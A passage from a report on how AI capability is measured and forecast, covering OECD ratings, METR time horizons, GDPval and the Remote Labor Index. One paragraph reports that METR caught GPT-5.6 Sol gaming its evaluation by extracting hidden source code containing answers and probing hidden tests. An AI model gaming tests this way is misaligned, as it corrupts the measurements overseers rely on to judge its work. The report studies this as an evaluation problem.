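| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, second-round estimate | 80–83% | 66–73% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
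| Adults at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

About 10% of adults score above Level 3 in literacy, so these estimates put AI at or above the level of about 90% of adults. In numeracy, that share was 57% if AI was rated at Level 2 and 88% if it was rated at Level 3.

The literacy estimate had risen from 55% in 2016. It rose most on the hardest questions, at Levels 4 and 5, where it went from 20% to 70%. On Level 3 questions it went from 48% to 68%. The experts therefore expected AI to do about as well on the hardest questions as on Level 3 questions, while people do worse as the levels rise. By these estimates, AI and adults with similar total scores would have answered different questions correctly.

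The numeracy result is much less reliable. Five experts thought AI could answer most of the questions and five thought it would do badly on most of them, so single votes often decided the outcome. Under a majority rule, a question that splits 15 experts eight to seven counts the same as one on which they all agree. If every question split eight to seven in AI's favour, its estimated score would be 100%, and one switched vote on each question could reduce it to 0%. The figures also implied that AI had got worse at numeracy since 2016, which the OECD itself called implausible.

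The experts disagreed partly because some imagined a separate program for each type of question, while others imagined one system that could handle all of them, including similar questions that were not on the test. When they discussed it, both groups agreed that a collection of narrow programs could solve the test and that general mathematical ability was beyond the technology of the time.

### Did AI solve both tests by 2026?

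The experts predicted that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question in the survey by 2026. They were probably right or very nearly right, but the evidence comes from other tests. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. Ku found near-perfect scores on the law school admission test, which requires closer reading than most adults ever do. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 article by the team behind the indicators, treats it as established that ChatGPT can outperform most students on PISA, the organisation's test for 15-year-olds.

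None of this proves that a model can answer *every* question, which the forecast requires. The forecast is more likely to hold for literacy than for numeracy, because the numeracy questions include images, graphs and tables. If a model consistently misread just one of them, as GPT-5.2 did with a drawing in Tufino's physics test, the forecast would be false for that model.

The experts seem to have been less successful at predicting how AI would achieve this. They discussed narrow programs, but the systems that now do well at school mathematics are general language models, which also write essays and answer law questions.

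### Why the OECD moved away from human tests

*AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two other kinds of human test that the OECD tried before it changed course. In June 2022, the OECD surveyed computer scientists online about science questions from PISA. The adult-skills studies had used small groups of experts who discussed their answers, and the OECD wanted to know whether independent ratings from a larger group would be more robust.

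A month later the OECD asked 12 experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from exams that certify people for occupations. In one, a nurse moves a paralysed patient. In others, a product designer creates a new lid for a container, or an administrative assistant summarises a set of emails. Such tasks are closer to work than a reading test is, but computer scientists often don't know what the tasks involve. Each task also mixes several abilities, so experts can't tell from a low rating which one AI lacks. In September the OECD therefore had experts rate the same tasks again, one required capability at a time.

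That had already moved the focus from tests towards abilities. The OECD's advisers, including Davis, had also raised the familiar objections that a machine's success on one task may not carry over to others, and that human tests take basic abilities for granted. In the OECD's example, counting the objects in a picture tests counting in a person but object recognition in a machine.

One alternative to human exams is to use ordinary AI benchmarks, which measure what systems actually do. But these mostly cover areas where researchers are already working, and they leave out tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for current systems. Many skills that matter at work have no good benchmark. Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo drew up criteria for choosing among existing tests and tried them on 36 benchmarks. The OECD decided to use benchmark results where it could and fill the gaps with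 expert judgement.

### Nine abilities and five levels

The OECD released the AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025, after five years of work. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop them, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Each indicator rates AI on a human ability using a scale from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for an AI that can reproduce every aspect of that ability.

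On the language scale, for example, keyword search is at level 1. Apple's Siri, at level 2, can produce grammatical sentences but has little knowledge or ability to reason. A level 3 system reliably understands and expresses meaning, and can do jobs such as scoring essays. At level 5, a system would recognise tone and humour, think critically, keep learning and pick up any language from a small amount of data.

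The OECD published these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating | Examples of what is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound reasoning, continuous learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, social robots | Inferring what people intend |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and logic software | Reliable work from everyday descriptions |
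| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Intention, judging its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Working in cluttered, changing places |
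| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work with people |

No single system achieves all the ratings in the table. The creativity rating comes from a program for board games and the manipulation rating from a robot arm. Language models alone would rate lower. The OECD's experts put them at level 2 for creativity, because the models depend on text that people have already written, and the OECD article gives them only level 1 for problem solving.

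To assign a level, the OECD's experts looked at benchmark results, competitions and the performance of individual systems, then judged which description fitted. There are thousands of tests for language, but few for social interaction and no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. For social interaction, the experts mostly compared well-known systems with the descriptions. They placed both GPT-4o and Sony's robot AIBO at level 2, although GPT-4o has a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO has a body and only basic skills in solving social problems.

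The OECD's accounts of the rule differ. In the chapter with the ratings, a system reaches a level if it consistently shows *most* aspects of the capability described at that level. In the methods chapter, it must manage *all* aspects up to that level. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 on the language scale, because the models invented facts, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along. The models got a 3 because they met most of the level 3 description, but they would have got a 2 under the stricter rule.

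The scales also place some problems at different levels of difficulty. On the knowledge scale, AI would stop inventing facts at level 5, and on the language scale, critical thinking appears only at level 5. But on the metacognition scale, a system starts to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. Fixing that weakness now would move AI up one level on one scale and two on another. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise these descriptions.

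### Are human abilities a stable yardstick?

The OECD's main argument for these scales is that human abilities change slowly. Across 19 countries, the distribution of adult literacy hardly changed between the 1990s and the 2010s. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner, as MMLU did in a little over four years. If the top of a scale is full human ability, better models can be placed higher on the same scale, so nobody has to create a new scale. Nine abilities are also easier to follow than the tens of thousands of tasks in occupational databases, and policymakers can use them to consider what schools should teach.

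This is a good argument for fixing the top of the scale, but a much weaker one for the levels below, which follow the history of AI more than differences among people. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved, and the upper ones describe what remained. The OECD says this indirectly explains why all nine ratings came out at 2 or 3. A level 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability, or that it has come as far in vision as in language.

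The change of method also made it harder to compare AI with people. The adult-skills studies could estimate what share of adults AI would match or beat, because the OECD had tested large numbers of adults on the same questions. The new indicators describe human abilities but don't measure any people, so nobody knows what share of people are at level 3 in language on the new scale. That question hardly makes sense anyway, because level 1 is keyword search.

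The OECD lists as a limitation that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the top level does not represent the same human standard on every scale. Level 5 in problem solving requires handling complex problems across science, law, education and medicine, which few people could do alone. Level 5 in language includes learning any language from a small amount of data, which would be remarkable in an adult. An AI could therefore fall short of level 5 on both scales and still do better than most people.

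The levels also assume that a system at one level can do what the lower levels require. Language models in 2024 did not fit this assumption. They could take in a problem stated in everyday words, which belongs to level 3 of the problem-solving scale, but the authors judged them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in models' answers to test questions. The single rating hides this pattern, but measuring each part of an ability separately would show it.

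The OECD also acknowledges that the abilities overlap, that the framework doesn't yet account for several AI systems working together, and that more capabilities may need their own scales. The scales have no level for abilities beyond human ones. In its chapter of ratings, the OECD says that many researchers may disagree with the judgements.

### The missing update and the measure of jobs

The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026 but seems to have missed that date. In June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition. In July the OECD still presented the indicators as a beta and said the first full version was still to come.

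That is a long delay for a measure meant to be responsive. The 2024 ratings covered an early preview of OpenAI's o1 but not the stronger reasoning models that followed. The experts thought the preview was too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, which requires, among other things, solving word problems like those on standardised human tests. Eight months after they settled the ratings, language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't prove that models have reached level 3, which also involves social and ethical reasoning, but a level 1 rating for language models is now very hard to defend.

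In 2026, the project produced a new measure of how close AI is to meeting the demands of different occupations. For each of the nine abilities, the OECD compares the level a job requires with the level AI has reached, and combines the results in an AI Capability Gap index. A low number means AI has most of what the job needs.

In an earlier, tentative example, the OECD compared AI's abilities with those a teacher needs to adapt lessons to different pupils. It judged that this requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI was rated 3, 2 and 2, so it fell short by two, three and two levels respectively, or seven in total if the shortfalls are simply added.

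Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the new measure covers roughly 900 occupations and that office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, at 0.8. Billing clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. Production jobs follow at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal and teaching jobs are both at 5.8, and community and social service jobs have the largest gap, at 6.4.

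GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, yet legal work is near the far end of this index. The two results are compatible because the index includes abilities that the exam leaves out, such as understanding people and making decisions that someone has to answer for. But neither the index nor the bar exam tests legal work itself. The index combines judgements about what lawyers need with judgements about what AI can do, and an error in either changes the gap.

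A total can also hide how soon a job might be affected. Suppose AI is one level short in three abilities for one job, and three levels short in a single ability for another. Both jobs have a gap of 3, but if AI gained one level in every ability, the first gap would close and the second would only shrink to 2. *Wealth Professional* reports that a one-level gain in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure well beyond clerical work, into computing, finance and parts of management. If the index uses the November 2024 levels, as seems likely without a newer edition, it may already understate how close AI is to some of those jobs.

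The OECD doesn't present the index as a forecast of unemployment. It warns that the effects on jobs will also depend on costs, regulation and whether organisations adopt the technology, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. A gap of zero means that AI might be able to do the work, but someone still has to check by giving it the work.

The OECD plans to rely less on judgement. It intends to identify the levels that existing benchmarks cover poorly and to start developing new tests for them in 2027. Its team calls the eventual goal "a PISA for AI", so the organisation, which has moved away from human exams, may end up running an exam designed for AI.

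### Monitoring risks instead of abilities

Other official bodies focus less on whether AI resembles a person. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results and degree of autonomy. Counting calculations is easy and requires no human baseline, but the total is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

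The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. The medical studies in which models did well alone but their users did badly show that test results can fail to predict usefulness. The warning applies to safety tests as much as to exams, so it also applies to the EU's approach.

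The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of leading models and reports trends by field, without an overall score. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 grouped cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. This approach measures how models perform on tasks and relates the results to human skill, but it covers only the fields the institute considers dangerous. The institute also tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can finish, a measure that forecasters now use widely.

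## What do forecasters use instead of exam scores?

Forecasters still predict exam scores, but since 2025 many have preferred time horizons, which rate a model by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks it can complete. Time horizons let forecasters compare models released years apart, which no exam has allowed for long. But they share several weaknesses with exams, and by May 2026 the best models had become too good for the tasks used to measure time horizons.

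### An SAT score as a sign of general AI

An exam score is one of four conditions in a well-known forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions into one forecast. The question resolves when a system can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by chatting with both, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner silver prize.
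- Score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020. The system sees only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

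The rules, which Matuschak reproduces in his online notes, also require a single "unified" system, so four separate programs packaged together would not count. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example.

A model may have met the SAT condition as early as March 2023. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports Ethan Mollick's February 2026 count, which credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition. Only the Atari game remained. His count is informal, and outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in GPT-4's training data. But if he is right, the question stayed open for almost three years after a model reached the required exam score.

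The question resolves only when a system has met all four conditions, so the forecast depends mostly on whichever takes longest. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of being met by some date, and the chances were independent, the chance of all four being met would be only 0.8⁴, or 41%. In a 2025 copy of the page, the median forecast was November 2027. By July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus's own list of questions was August 2028, although models had improved a lot in between. GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so the Atari game may no longer be too hard for the best models, but the question could remain open simply because nobody has run the test.

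### The 2021 forecasts of MMLU and MATH

Questions about a single score are easier to judge. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting company, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. Steinhardt had expected it to stay hard for some time, so he was surprised when the forecasters predicted a score above 50% by 2025.

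The first forecasts came due in June 2022, and those for MATH and MMLU were far too low. The best MATH score was 50.3%. Forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so models reached that level about three years early. On MMLU, they had expected 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. The forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. The results on the other two benchmarks, which tested recognition of images and video, were less surprising.

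Hypermind's website may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were, because it limited how wide a range they could enter. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster gave a 40% chance that, without that limit, the MMLU result would have fallen inside a 90% interval, but thought the MATH result would almost certainly still have been a surprise. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, also described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

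Forecasts for June 2023 were better. *AI forecasting two years in* compares Hypermind's forecasters with Metaculus and with a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting. The institute's panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events in general. Steinhardt concluded that the experts did well, and better than the superforecasters. A year earlier, he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. The panel had an advantage over Hypermind's original group because it made its predictions a year later.

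### Why a correct forecast may say little

A forecaster can predict a score correctly and still learn little about what the model will be able to do. Suppose that someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be useful to working mathematicians by a certain date. If it will be, a score above 50% on MATH is 95% likely by then, and if it won't, such a score is still 70% likely. Learning for certain that a model will pass 50% then raises the chance of usefulness to

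0.3 × 0.95/(0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 37%

The forecast is not very useful here because models that can't help mathematicians would probably pass the test too. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem with exam scores. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* pointed out that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. METR thought models struggled more with long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill each step needed.

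Exams also saturate too quickly for long-range forecasts. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. METR addressed this by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, based on how long people take to complete them.

The resulting chart became far better known than most benchmarks. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying it for signs that AI progress is slowing or speeding up, and AI companies competing for the longest horizon.

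### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In its current version, the calculation has five steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others more than a working day. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result.
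2. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
3. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times. (In the original study it was about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
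4. **Fit a curve.** A logistic regression estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises.
5. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *H* is the model's 50% horizon. This is very close to the formula of item response theory, with log₂ *H* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that difficulty comes from how long people take rather than from how many of them fail.

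The slope *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at a 50% chance of success and ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, at 80%. If *β* is 0.6, getting from 50% to 80% takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length. Since 2^2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 65% of the time on five-hour tasks and 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

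Real models can be close to this example or far from it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's first published horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. A few months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of almost 11. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice GPT-5's at 50%, but only two minutes longer at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, but the choice of success rate can greatly change how any two models compare.

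METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the task. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work by itself. On tasks they complete, models are usually several times faster than people.

### Estimates and doubling times

The table shows how quickly the 50% horizon has grown. All the figures except the last are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last is the estimate Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026).

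| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

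METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures for the models from January are somewhat different.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days on the original set of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (107 to 161). For those released since 2024, it is 89 days, and METR gives no interval.

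Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates continues. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, two years of growth would give a horizon of about 70 hours (less than two working weeks) at the slowest rate and nearly 1,600 hours (most of a working year) at the fastest.

Even a forecaster who used the new measure soon proved too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The long-run trend had implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

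### When the models outgrew the tasks

In May 2026, only 14 months after introducing the measure, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The scale has no upper limit, but when a model completes nearly every task, there is very little data for fitting the upper end of the curve. MMLU had developed much the same problem, but more slowly.

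The problem was visible before then. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of those. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, or about 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that METR really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

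Cheating then made the estimates even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Human exams have the same problem when a candidate has seen the answer key beforehand, but this model obtained the answers during the test.

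By September METR (2026) was relying on other evidence, and it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks. One was a race to train a small language model on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at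 scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

### Are long tasks hard for machines?

The time horizon orders tasks by how long they take people, so it depends, much as exams do, on the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. METR found evidence for this assumption in 2025, when models completed nearly all the tasks that took people less than four minutes and very few of those that took more than four hours.

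Among tasks of similar length, though, human time is a poor guide to which ones a model will complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should have succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR found that over six attempts at each, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have had the same result in all six attempts on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶), not about two-thirds. Most of these tasks were therefore easy or hard for GPT-5 for reasons other than their length.

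As with exams, the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates were still within the old confidence intervals. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models' estimates went down and newer models' went up. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the larger set an improvement.

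Doubling the task length also may not always mean the same gain in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes this problem in all measures of AI capability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a small improvement, while going from two-day to four-day tasks might require a model to plan in a new way.

### Which people, and which tasks?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises both the tasks METR used and the people it timed on them, calling the human sample exceedingly small and biased towards METR's peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This shows that they were qualified, but not that there were enough of them or that they were representative.

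Such a bias would affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If a more typical group of programmers took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias varied with task length. That is harder to rule out for the longest tasks, because METR estimated most of their times rather than timing people.

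METR also believes that its times overstate how long the tasks would take someone who knows the project. A professional at work remembers earlier conversations and the existing code, while METR's contractors start without that context. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

On the tasks themselves, Witkin and METR agree about many of the facts. METR's own paper lists differences from real work, and Witkin quotes several of them:

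- A program marks every task, which limits how open-ended it can be.
- The models don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish mistakes.

METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

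METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons in other fields, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, to find out whether the trend is limited to software. METR cautions that much of this data is less robust. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in one field were a hundredth as long as in software, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of only about seven minutes in that field.

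### Is a 50% success rate too low?

When Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that it had done so only at a 50% success rate. An employer would rarely give unsupervised work to someone who got half of it wrong. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with these systems, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required a success rate of 80% or 95%.

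A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. With a slope of 0.6, as in the example, reaching a 99% chance of success (log-odds of 4.6) means halving the task length from the 50% horizon 4.6/0.6, or about 7.7, times. The 99% horizon would therefore be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or three minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is ten hours.

METR reports the 80% horizon but considers a 99% horizon impractical to measure. It would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to faulty ones. If one task in 50 is broken so that nobody can pass it, even a perfect model can't get above 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

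### Horizons on real research tasks

OpenAI has started to publish how often its agents complete real research tasks at the company. In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show the famous charts are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Forecasters have also estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam finds those estimates more than 30 times too long for this work. Part of the gap arises because METR used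 people who were new to each task. Naam accepts that someone familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster, but that would not explain the whole gap.

He also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. Whether OpenAI's figures support this depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. We can fit a rough version of METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows how agents could get much better at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before on short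 ones.

OpenAI's figures also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

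## Is it better to measure work and its results?

Tests of real work, trials in workplaces and economic records are better evidence of how useful AI is than exams are, but they don't replace exams. They cost more or take longer, and their results depend more on things other than the model, such as graders' judgement or the price of a subscription.

### Tests made of paid work

A *work sample* is a test made of real or realistic job tasks, graded on the finished product. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP), is meant to cover a wide range of office work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

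Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quotation as a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report from the notes of two field investigators. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, and decide which is better or call it a tie. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI also has an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and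 Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, but gives neither model's score.

A score of 50% on GDPval would be slightly below equality with professionals, because ties count toward the score. If two equally good professionals tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each wins half of the rest and scores *t* + (1 − *t*)/2. GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14% of the time, and at that rate a model equal to the professionals would score 57%. It won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%, so the graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's.

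The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Their main source was Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, where they paid freelancers an average of $41 for each old project. The index has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken 29 hours, and the median price was $200. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a stone of a different cut.

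Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system, Manus, passed on six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Failed attempts included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

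Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reproduces the ranking of 10 November, which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project out of 240.

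### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, the top score on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was 4%. Different models held the two records, but GPT-5.2 alone shows a similar gap. It scored 71% on GDPval at a very high reasoning setting and 2.5% on the RLI at a medium one.

Both tests give the model everything it needs for the task, so missing information doesn't explain the difference either. Brand and Burnham point to the length of the freelance projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. Most GDPval tasks produce a document or spreadsheet, while many freelance projects produce an animation or a 3D model.

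The type of output is the more convincing of these two explanations. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose, so it concluded that time horizons did not suit this kind of work. For example, a professional can sometimes transcribe music quickly, but the models still could not do it. They could, however, finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

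The standard for success also differs. A GDPval grader can prefer a report overall despite a flaw, but a client may reject an entire architecture project because the floor plan doesn't match the sketches. The risk of failure grows with each part of a project, as it does with each step of a long task. If a model had an independent 74% chance of getting each of five parts right, it would get all five right in only 22% of projects.

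Early models also had less time and fewer tools for the freelance projects. Brand and Burnham report that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. The usual budget was $50 per project, but Claude Fable 5 had $150 because it cost more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% probably came from better tools and larger budgets. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier tool upgrade, so better tools alone do not explain the rise.

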